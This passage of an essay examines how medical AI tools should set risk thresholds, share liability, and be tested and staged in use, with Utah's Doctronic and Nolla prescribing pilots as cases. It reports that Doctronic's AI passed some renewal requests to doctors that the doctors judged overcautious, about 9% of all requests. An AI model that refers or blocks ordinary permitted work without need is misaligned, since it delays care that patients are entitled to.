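Here u(low) and u(high) are the utilities of the worse and better outcomes, and *p* is the probability of the better one. The person starts with the utility of the worse outcome, since she will get at least that, and adds the possible gain in utility multiplied by a weight, r(p). If r(p) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than *p*, she is risk-avoidant, because she gives the chance of doing better less weight than its probability.

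Suppose a caller with chest pain has a 1.5% chance of an emergency. Staying at home is worth 100 to her if she is well and 0 if she is having an emergency. Going to hospital is worth 98 either way, because treatment works but she loses a day. If she stays at home, she has a 98.5% chance of the better outcome.

| Attitude to risk | r(p) | REU of staying at home | Choice | Goes to hospital if her risk is above |
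|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-avoidant | *p*² | 97.0 | Hospital | 1% |
| Neutral | *p* | 98.5 | Home | 2% |
| Risk-seeking | √*p* | 99.2 | Home | 4% |

The three callers have the same symptoms and utilities, but their treatment thresholds range from 1% to 4%. A service that uses 2% for everyone would keep the risk-avoidant caller at home against her reasonable wishes.

Defenders of the standard theory reply that someone who dreads an untreated emergency should give it a lower utility. If the caller valued it at −100 instead of 0, ordinary expected utility would also give a threshold of 1%. A single choice therefore can't show which theory describes her better. A triage service would use 1% in either case, so it doesn't need to know.

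The level of acceptable risk is harder to set when a service and its callers reasonably disagree. Suppose 10,000 callers each have a 1.5% risk of an emergency. If they all stay at home, the 150 people with emergencies lose 98 points each, or 14,700 in total. If they all go to hospital, the 9,850 well people lose 2 points each, or 19,700 in total. The service therefore does less harm overall by keeping them at home. It handles so many calls that it can predict the total fairly well, so it has little reason to be risk-avoidant. But each caller gets only one outcome, and if all 10,000 are risk-avoidant, they would all rather go to hospital.

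### Adjusting the threshold to the patient

One response is to let each patient's values affect the threshold. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal to do this by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues in radiology, philosophy and AI. They compare three designs:

1. The software applies one fixed threshold, often set by programmers, and tells the doctor only whether to investigate.
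2. The software sets a personal threshold from the patient's answers about risk, without the doctor's judgement.
3. The software also shows the doctor the probability of disease, and the doctor decides with the patient's wishes in mind.

Creel and colleagues recommend the third design. Before the examination, patients would answer a short questionnaire, for example on whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour or risk missing a cancer. Patient focus groups at two American universities also rejected the designs that left the doctor out.

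A fixed threshold also hides useful information. If the software recommends follow-up only above 80%, a doctor who sees no recommendation can't tell whether the probability was 79% or 5%. *Probability, Personalization, and Risk in Medical AI*, Creel's lecture for computer science students, adds that this makes it harder for junior clinicians to develop their judgement. The lecture also suggests that the software could instead show the probability together with a "second opinion" based on the patient's values. Creel warns against guessing those values from a patient's culture and recommends asking the patient.

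The first objection to the proposal is that the questionnaire may not measure what is needed to set the threshold. A patient might accept surgery to avoid a 20% chance of missing a cancer but not to avoid a 0.1% chance, and the sample question gives no probabilities. Better questions would include them, though many people find small probabilities hard to interpret.

A personal threshold, like any other, works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model understates women's risk, a woman may stay at home against her stated wishes, and the hospital might attribute this to her preferences.

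A cautious patient's choice may also harm other people. If 10,000 callers with a 1.5% risk choose a 1% threshold, the line sends 9,850 well people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and sicker patients may wait longer as a result. This objection is strong for ambulances and emergency beds, but much weaker for a biopsy that a patient could have next week, because she bears most of the harm from either error.

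Personal thresholds suit unhurried decisions that mainly affect the patient, such as whether to investigate a slow-growing lump. Someone with crushing chest pain doesn't have time to fill in a questionnaire about risk. A medical phone line therefore needs a default threshold that its funders have openly chosen, though it can still let a worried caller speak to a nurse.

### How liability shifts tolerance

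A doctor who applies a patient's threshold may also worry about being sued. Under the earlier rough estimate, one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless referrals, which implies referring anyone whose risk is above about 2%. If the worry makes a miss seem twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. Patients rarely sue over a needless referral, so fear of a lawsuit does little to raise the threshold.

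For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians about a hypothetical system that recommends drug doses. The physicians expected errors from unrepresentative data, inaccurate records and missing information, such as what a doctor learns at the bedside. They still considered their own judgement the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they or their colleagues would defer to the software in a busy hospital. They were also unsure how AI would change the ways they protect themselves legally, including what they write in patients' records.

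Ten interviews are too few to show how common these worries are, but larger studies that Mansi and Riedl cite support some of what the interviews found. Doctors who fear lawsuits order extra tests, refer more patients to specialists or avoid some kinds of work, which raises costs without clearly improving care. Doctors also misjudge their legal risk, and often don't change their view of it when the law changes. A law protecting doctors who use AI responsibly might therefore have little effect on their behaviour for years.

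Mansi and Riedl point out that liability could lead doctors to follow bad advice from an AI if they think a court will blame them for ignoring it. It could also lead doctors to ignore the AI altogether if they expect to be blamed whatever they do, and patients would then lose its benefits.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that both fears have some basis. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants blamed the doctor less for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

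Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a stronger effect in radiology in 2025. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI detected, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow up every AI alert, including those she thinks are false. She also has less to fear from a mistake that the AI makes too, although it harms the patient just as much. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, so actual verdicts may differ.

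Courts could reduce the pressure on doctors by asking whether a doctor's policy was reasonable across all her patients, instead of focusing on the one she missed. Berz's proposal to make any duty to follow AI depend on approval and transparency would also give doctors a clearer standard. Without a clearer standard, many doctors will decide how much risk to accept by guessing what a jury would think.

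### Who should answer for errors

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement among doctors, hospitals and companies is about who is responsible when a device fails.

Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their main argument, that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The argument is convincing for faults in the model. A nurse has no way to discover that a triage tool misses heart attacks in women, whereas the developer can test for this before selling the tool.

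The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, would divide responsibility more widely. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA called for risk-based oversight in its response to the FDA, then published a separate framework on responsibility at the end of October. The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues patients are safe only if each of these groups is accountable for its own part.

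Business groups are more concerned about the drawbacks of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's two axes but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. That is reasonable where clinicians can check the output, but where they can't, they could be held responsible for errors they had no way to catch.

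Each side's position fits its interests, since provider groups want fewer lawsuits and the Chamber's members include device makers. The AMA's division is the most sensible starting point because different people can prevent different errors. On the chest-pain line, the developer should be responsible for a hidden weakness in the model, the hospital for choosing a bad threshold or cancelling the call-backs, and the nurse for ignoring obvious breathlessness.

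A developer that was liable for every missed heart attack but not for needless trips could also protect itself by lowering the alarm threshold until the tool sent almost everyone to hospital. The hospital would then bear the cost of the needless trips, even though it had not chosen the threshold. A contract could prevent this by letting the hospital set the threshold and making the developer liable only if the tool performs worse than promised at that setting.

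Some misses will result from the threshold and be nobody's fault. Sweden and New Zealand compensate many injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. A similar scheme for AI errors would pay the families of people harmed by a reasonable policy. A health service could then publish the miss rate it accepts with less fear that lawyers would use it against the service.

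## Testing and revising the decision in use

A health service that publishes the rate of serious errors it will accept still has to check that its AI tool stays below that rate. For rare errors, this takes far more cases than most people expect, and a software update can change the result.

### From a tolerance to a number of cases

Suppose a tool makes serious errors at a rate *p*, and doctors check *n* of its decisions and find none. If the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the clean run is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

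(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the rule of thumb behind the earlier estimate for 1,000 calls without a death.

| Cases checked, with no serious errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
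| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, a service needs about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors. If reviewers find one, the upper confidence limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases reviewed, so the service needs about 4,700 cases in total.

Requiring a record with no deaths can also exclude good tools. The nurses on the chest-pain line have 1 preventable death per 5,000 calls, so showing that the tool is no worse would take 15,000 calls without a death. The tool is in fact safer, causing 12 deaths per 100,000 calls compared with the nurses' 20. But that is still an average of 1.8 deaths in 15,000 calls, so the tool has only about a 17% chance of causing none. The service would do better to count missed heart attacks, which are 50 times as common as the deaths they lead to.

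Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests for harmful AI outputs and stresses that the cases must be roughly independent and resemble those in real use. Ten requests from one patient provide less evidence than ten from different patients. The people checking must also notice the errors; if they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that this is a realistic concern.

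### How much evidence to ask for

The rule of three leaves open how sure a service should be before it releases a tool. That depends on what the service already knew and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *u* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the tool's error rate is unacceptable. Let C(release) be the harm from releasing a bad tool, and C(delay) the harm from keeping a good one from patients. By the same reasoning as the treatment threshold for a patient, release is better when:

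*u* / (1 − *u*) < C(delay) / C(release)

Each clean case lowers *u*. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the tool is bad by a bad tool's chance of producing a clean case, divided by a good tool's chance. If a bad tool makes serious errors in 1% of cases and a good one in 0.1%, each clean case multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The table gives the approximate number of clean cases needed before release.

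| A wrong release is as bad as | 20% chance at the start that the tool is bad | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 needless delays | 25 | 180 | 330 |
| 20 needless delays | 180 | 330 | 480 |
| 100 needless delays | 360 | 510 | 660 |

An acne cream might belong in the top row and a clot-dissolving drug in the bottom one. The middle figure of 330 is close to the 299 error-free cases that Kaur calculates are needed to rule out an error rate of 1%. If the error rates were ten times lower, every figure in the table would be about ten times higher.

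Small improvements are much harder to establish than large ones. About 250 error-free cases make a 1% error rate ten times less likely relative to a 0.1% rate, but Kaur finds that it takes 458 to do the same relative to a 0.5% rate. A run of 520 error-free cases hardly separates a rate of 1 error in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, since it lowers the odds of the higher rate by only about a quarter.

The Bayesian rule's weak point is its starting probability, which is a judgement. A manufacturer would naturally choose a low one, so the service or regulator should choose it, along with the two costs, before anyone sees the results.

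### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah is trying staged release on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company for a limited time, and has done so for two services that prescribe drugs. Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026, and Nolla Health's AI has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026. Nolla's AI uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved topical treatments. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

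The Doctronic figures below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's stages. The last two rows use the rule of three.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
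| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Limit on serious errors if the approval stage is clean | 1.2% | 3% |
| Limit if both of these stages are clean | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's smaller numbers are defensible because harm from the wrong acne cream is usually mild and reversible. Doctronic's drug list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake can cause a serious bleed or a stroke. For those drugs, 0.24% is a high rate not to have ruled out.

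Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human review. It sets no acceptable level for any of these measures. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks are not met. Either side can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The state can therefore stop the pilot, but there is no stated error rate at which it must. Patient numbers alone can't serve as a stopping rule, because a tool could reach its 250th patient after making many mistakes.

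ASCO AI in Oncology also describes Nolla's stages by patient numbers but gives no error rate for moving between them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow a safety protocol and provides for outside auditors to validate its statistics. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

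Doctors objected to the earlier pilot, with Doctronic. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter saying that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It is also unclear how federal law applies. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

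### What Doctronic's results can show

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* from its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic rated no disagreement between the AI and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. These results are reassuring about the service, but they are little evidence of what the AI would do alone, because doctors approved every prescription. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

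Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, after five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor had agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The 97% figure overstates agreement because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

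The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem the AI never asked about. The state has started an independent review.

The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals, or about 9% of all requests, overcautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Overcaution is sensible as long as a doctor handles the referrals quickly, since a patient who runs out of heart medicine can also come to harm.

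The American College of Physicians rightly objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether the doctor wants a more recent blood test or spots a dangerous renewal. The same limitation applies to Nolla's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. That rate could leave nearly 20 disagreements among 500 patients, and their importance depends on what they were about.

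The published results do not give the number of cases, but after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, which covers only 250 patients. Even if none of those 250 patients had a serious error, that could not rule out a true rate of 1 in 100. The evidence for any single drug would be far weaker. If 1,250 patients each renewed one prescription, spread evenly over Doctronic's 191 drugs, there would be six or seven patients per drug. With no serious errors among seven patients, the true rate for that drug could still be about 35%.

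The plan for the next phase is also unclear. The agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If reviewers found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for that phase would be 0.3% with full review and 3% with the sample.

Neither figure shows whether patients do better or worse than they would with ordinary renewals, which doctors often approve without seeing the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) did take into account the information doctors routinely have when they renew a prescription, when it examined whether to require access to patients' health records. To compare outcomes, the state would need to follow similar patients who renew in the usual way.

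### Four stages and when to stop

Standards exist for reporting early live use and trials of medical AI, but Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that none sets a numerical threshold a system must meet before such a study is justified. The chest-pain line can illustrate, with invented figures, how a service might attach a trigger to each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Example of a trigger for stopping |
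|---|---|---|
| Silent testing | The tool assesses every call, but nurses don't see its outputs | It finds 72 or fewer of the first 100 heart attacks |
| Supervised use | A nurse sees each output and decides | Nurses accept more than a fifth of the wrong outputs planted in practice calls |
| Comparative trial | The service assigns callers at random to the tool or a nurse | An interim check finds clearly more missed heart attacks with the tool |
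| Monitoring | The tool acts alone | The service learns of more than 75 missed heart attacks in a month |

The nurses find 80% of heart attacks. In silent testing, a tool as good as they are would find 72 or fewer out of 100 only about 3% of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to stop. Silent testing exposes callers to no new risk, but the tool may flag a heart attack in a caller the nurse has cleared. The service should have someone review such disagreements within minutes and ring the caller back if necessary.

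Supervised use tests the nurses as well as the tool, because their corrections will keep many of the tool's errors from reaching patients. The service therefore has to record both the tool's original output and the final decision, or a dangerous tool checked by alert nurses will look safe enough to use without supervision.

A comparative trial needs a committee that can see the interim results and is independent of the manufacturer. If the committee checked every month and stopped the trial whenever a result had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, a tool as good as the nurses could have up to a 46% chance of being stopped within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter threshold avoids most of these false alarms but lets a bad tool run for longer. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

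Once the tool acts alone, it is expected to miss about 50 heart attacks a month on 100,000 calls a year, and chance would almost never push the number above the trigger of 75. If a faulty update halved its sensitivity, it would miss about 230 a month and reach the trigger in roughly ten days. A service that waited for deaths to rise would detect the fault later, because deaths would increase only from one a month to nearly five. Most services won't hear about every miss. If this one heard about three in ten, it would learn of about 15 a month normally and about 70 a month after the fault, so a lower trigger would still work as long as that share stayed the same.

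Random checks of a small sample are much less likely to catch rare errors than common ones. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000. A 5% sample would contain none of the month's ten errors about 60% of the time, so services also need reports from pharmacists, patients and hospitals.

Many results will fall between a clear pass and a clear failure. Bellibatlu and colleagues use confidence intervals to classify each result as a pass, a fail or inconclusive. If the tolerance is 1%, 100 cases without an error is an inconclusive result, because the true error rate could still be 3%. The service should then stay at the same stage and collect more cases. Moving on after a fixed number of patients would treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

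### Testing AI as clinicians are tested

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests assessing generative AI devices for competence. The approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. MedTech Dive describes that process for clinicians as exams, supervision and public reporting. A device would first have to meet set benchmarks, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical settings.

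According to the FDA, a generative device can receive more kinds of input, and produce more kinds of output, than anyone could test. Likewise, no examiner tests a new doctor on every disease, and few health services could state a doctor's serious error rate to within 1 in 1,000. TechTarget reports that the physician Eric Bressman argues for a licensing framework for AI because AI tools increasingly function like clinicians. He notes that medicine standardised training to protect patients from unproven practitioners.

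An exam is weaker evidence about software, however. Examiners can assume that a doctor who handles hard cases will also handle easy ones, but they can't assume this of a model. A manufacturer can also replace the tested model overnight. And a medical licence covers a very wide range of work, which would be reckless for a tool tested on one task. Competence testing makes most sense if each licence covers a single intended purpose and expires when the model changes substantially. Supervised practice should count for more than the exam, because it includes callers who ramble, leave things out or misunderstand the question.

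### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Under the Bayesian rule, this could be reasonable if monitoring would reveal a bad tool quickly. Suppose the tool has a 50% chance of being bad at the start, and releasing a bad tool does as much harm as 100 needless delays if nobody notices the problem for a year. The service needs about 510 clean cases before release. If monitoring would reveal the problem within a month, releasing a bad tool does about a twelfth of the harm, and the service needs only about 230.

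That saving depends on effective monitoring, but Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. Owens considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, and says they don't always do so. A lawyer interviewed for the same article expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies' own updates. A company that profits from a device has a reason to be slow in finding its faults, so the outside auditors in Nolla's agreement are a better model.

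The main moral objection to early release is that early patients bear the risk while later ones get the safer product. If a tool with a 1% serious error rate reaches 10,000 people before anyone notices, about 100 of them suffer a serious error. Monitoring can't help those patients if the harm is irreversible. So the case for early release is much stronger for a tool that recommends acne cream than for one that decides who gets an ambulance.

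Early patients may also gain, particularly if they have poor care now. The article *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, notes that Utah's renewal pilot is meant to help with problems such as rural doctor shortages. A patient who would otherwise go without medicine could reasonably accept a less proven tool. But people with the least access to doctors may then carry more of the risk, with less real choice about it. A regulator that accepts more uncertainty should therefore limit how many people use the tool before the next review, tell them that it is still being tested, offer them a doctor on request and guarantee compensation for injuries.

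The FDA already allows something similar on a small scale through its TEMPO pilot, which lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI.

### What should reopen the decision

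A model update is the clearest reason to reassess the decision, and some updates deliberately change the balance of errors. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its referrals overcautious. That could well help patients, but the 91% agreement rate was measured before such a change. A tool that approves more requests will probably approve some that the old version rightly referred.

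Updates can also come from another company, because many medical products run on a general model that their manufacturer doesn't control. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in such a model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A hospital could insist that the supplier keep the old version running until the new one passes a test. Instead of repeating the whole trial, the hospital could run both versions on 3,000 stored cases, and if they disagreed on 60, doctors could concentrate on those. This comparison would not reveal errors that both versions share, or show how patients respond to different questions.

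A new patient group or hospital can be as good a reason for a review as a new model. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well, but its area under the curve was only 0.60 when researchers tried it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it to local data raised this to 0.75. A change in the information a model receives should also prompt a review, for example if a hospital's new record system no longer passes on blood pressure readings.

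AI tools tend to gain new uses gradually. TechTarget reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety, but hopes to add some, including diabetes medicines, once the system has proved safe. Hundreds of problem-free renewals of blood pressure tablets would be poor evidence that the system can safely handle injections that can dangerously lower blood sugar. For each new class of drug, a doctor should again approve every prescription at first.

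Finally, a tool can stop being acceptable because ordinary care has improved. The chest-pain tool acting alone prevents more deaths than unaided nurses do, but fewer than nurses who see its estimates. If the service later hires enough nurses to work that way, it should stop letting the tool act alone, even though the tool is no less accurate. People may not notice this kind of change, because it produces no incident or alarm. The simplest remedy is to give the approval an expiry date. Utah's agreements last 12 months, and Doctronic can request only one extension of up to another 12, so the state has to decide again even if nothing has gone wrong.

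A hospital should set a fixed date for reconsidering its refusals as well as its approvals. A hospital that rejected a tool in 2024 because the tool missed too many heart attacks may now be able to buy a much better version, or may have lost half its nurses. Patients who go without a useful tool rarely know to complain, so the hospital can't rely on complaints to prompt a review.
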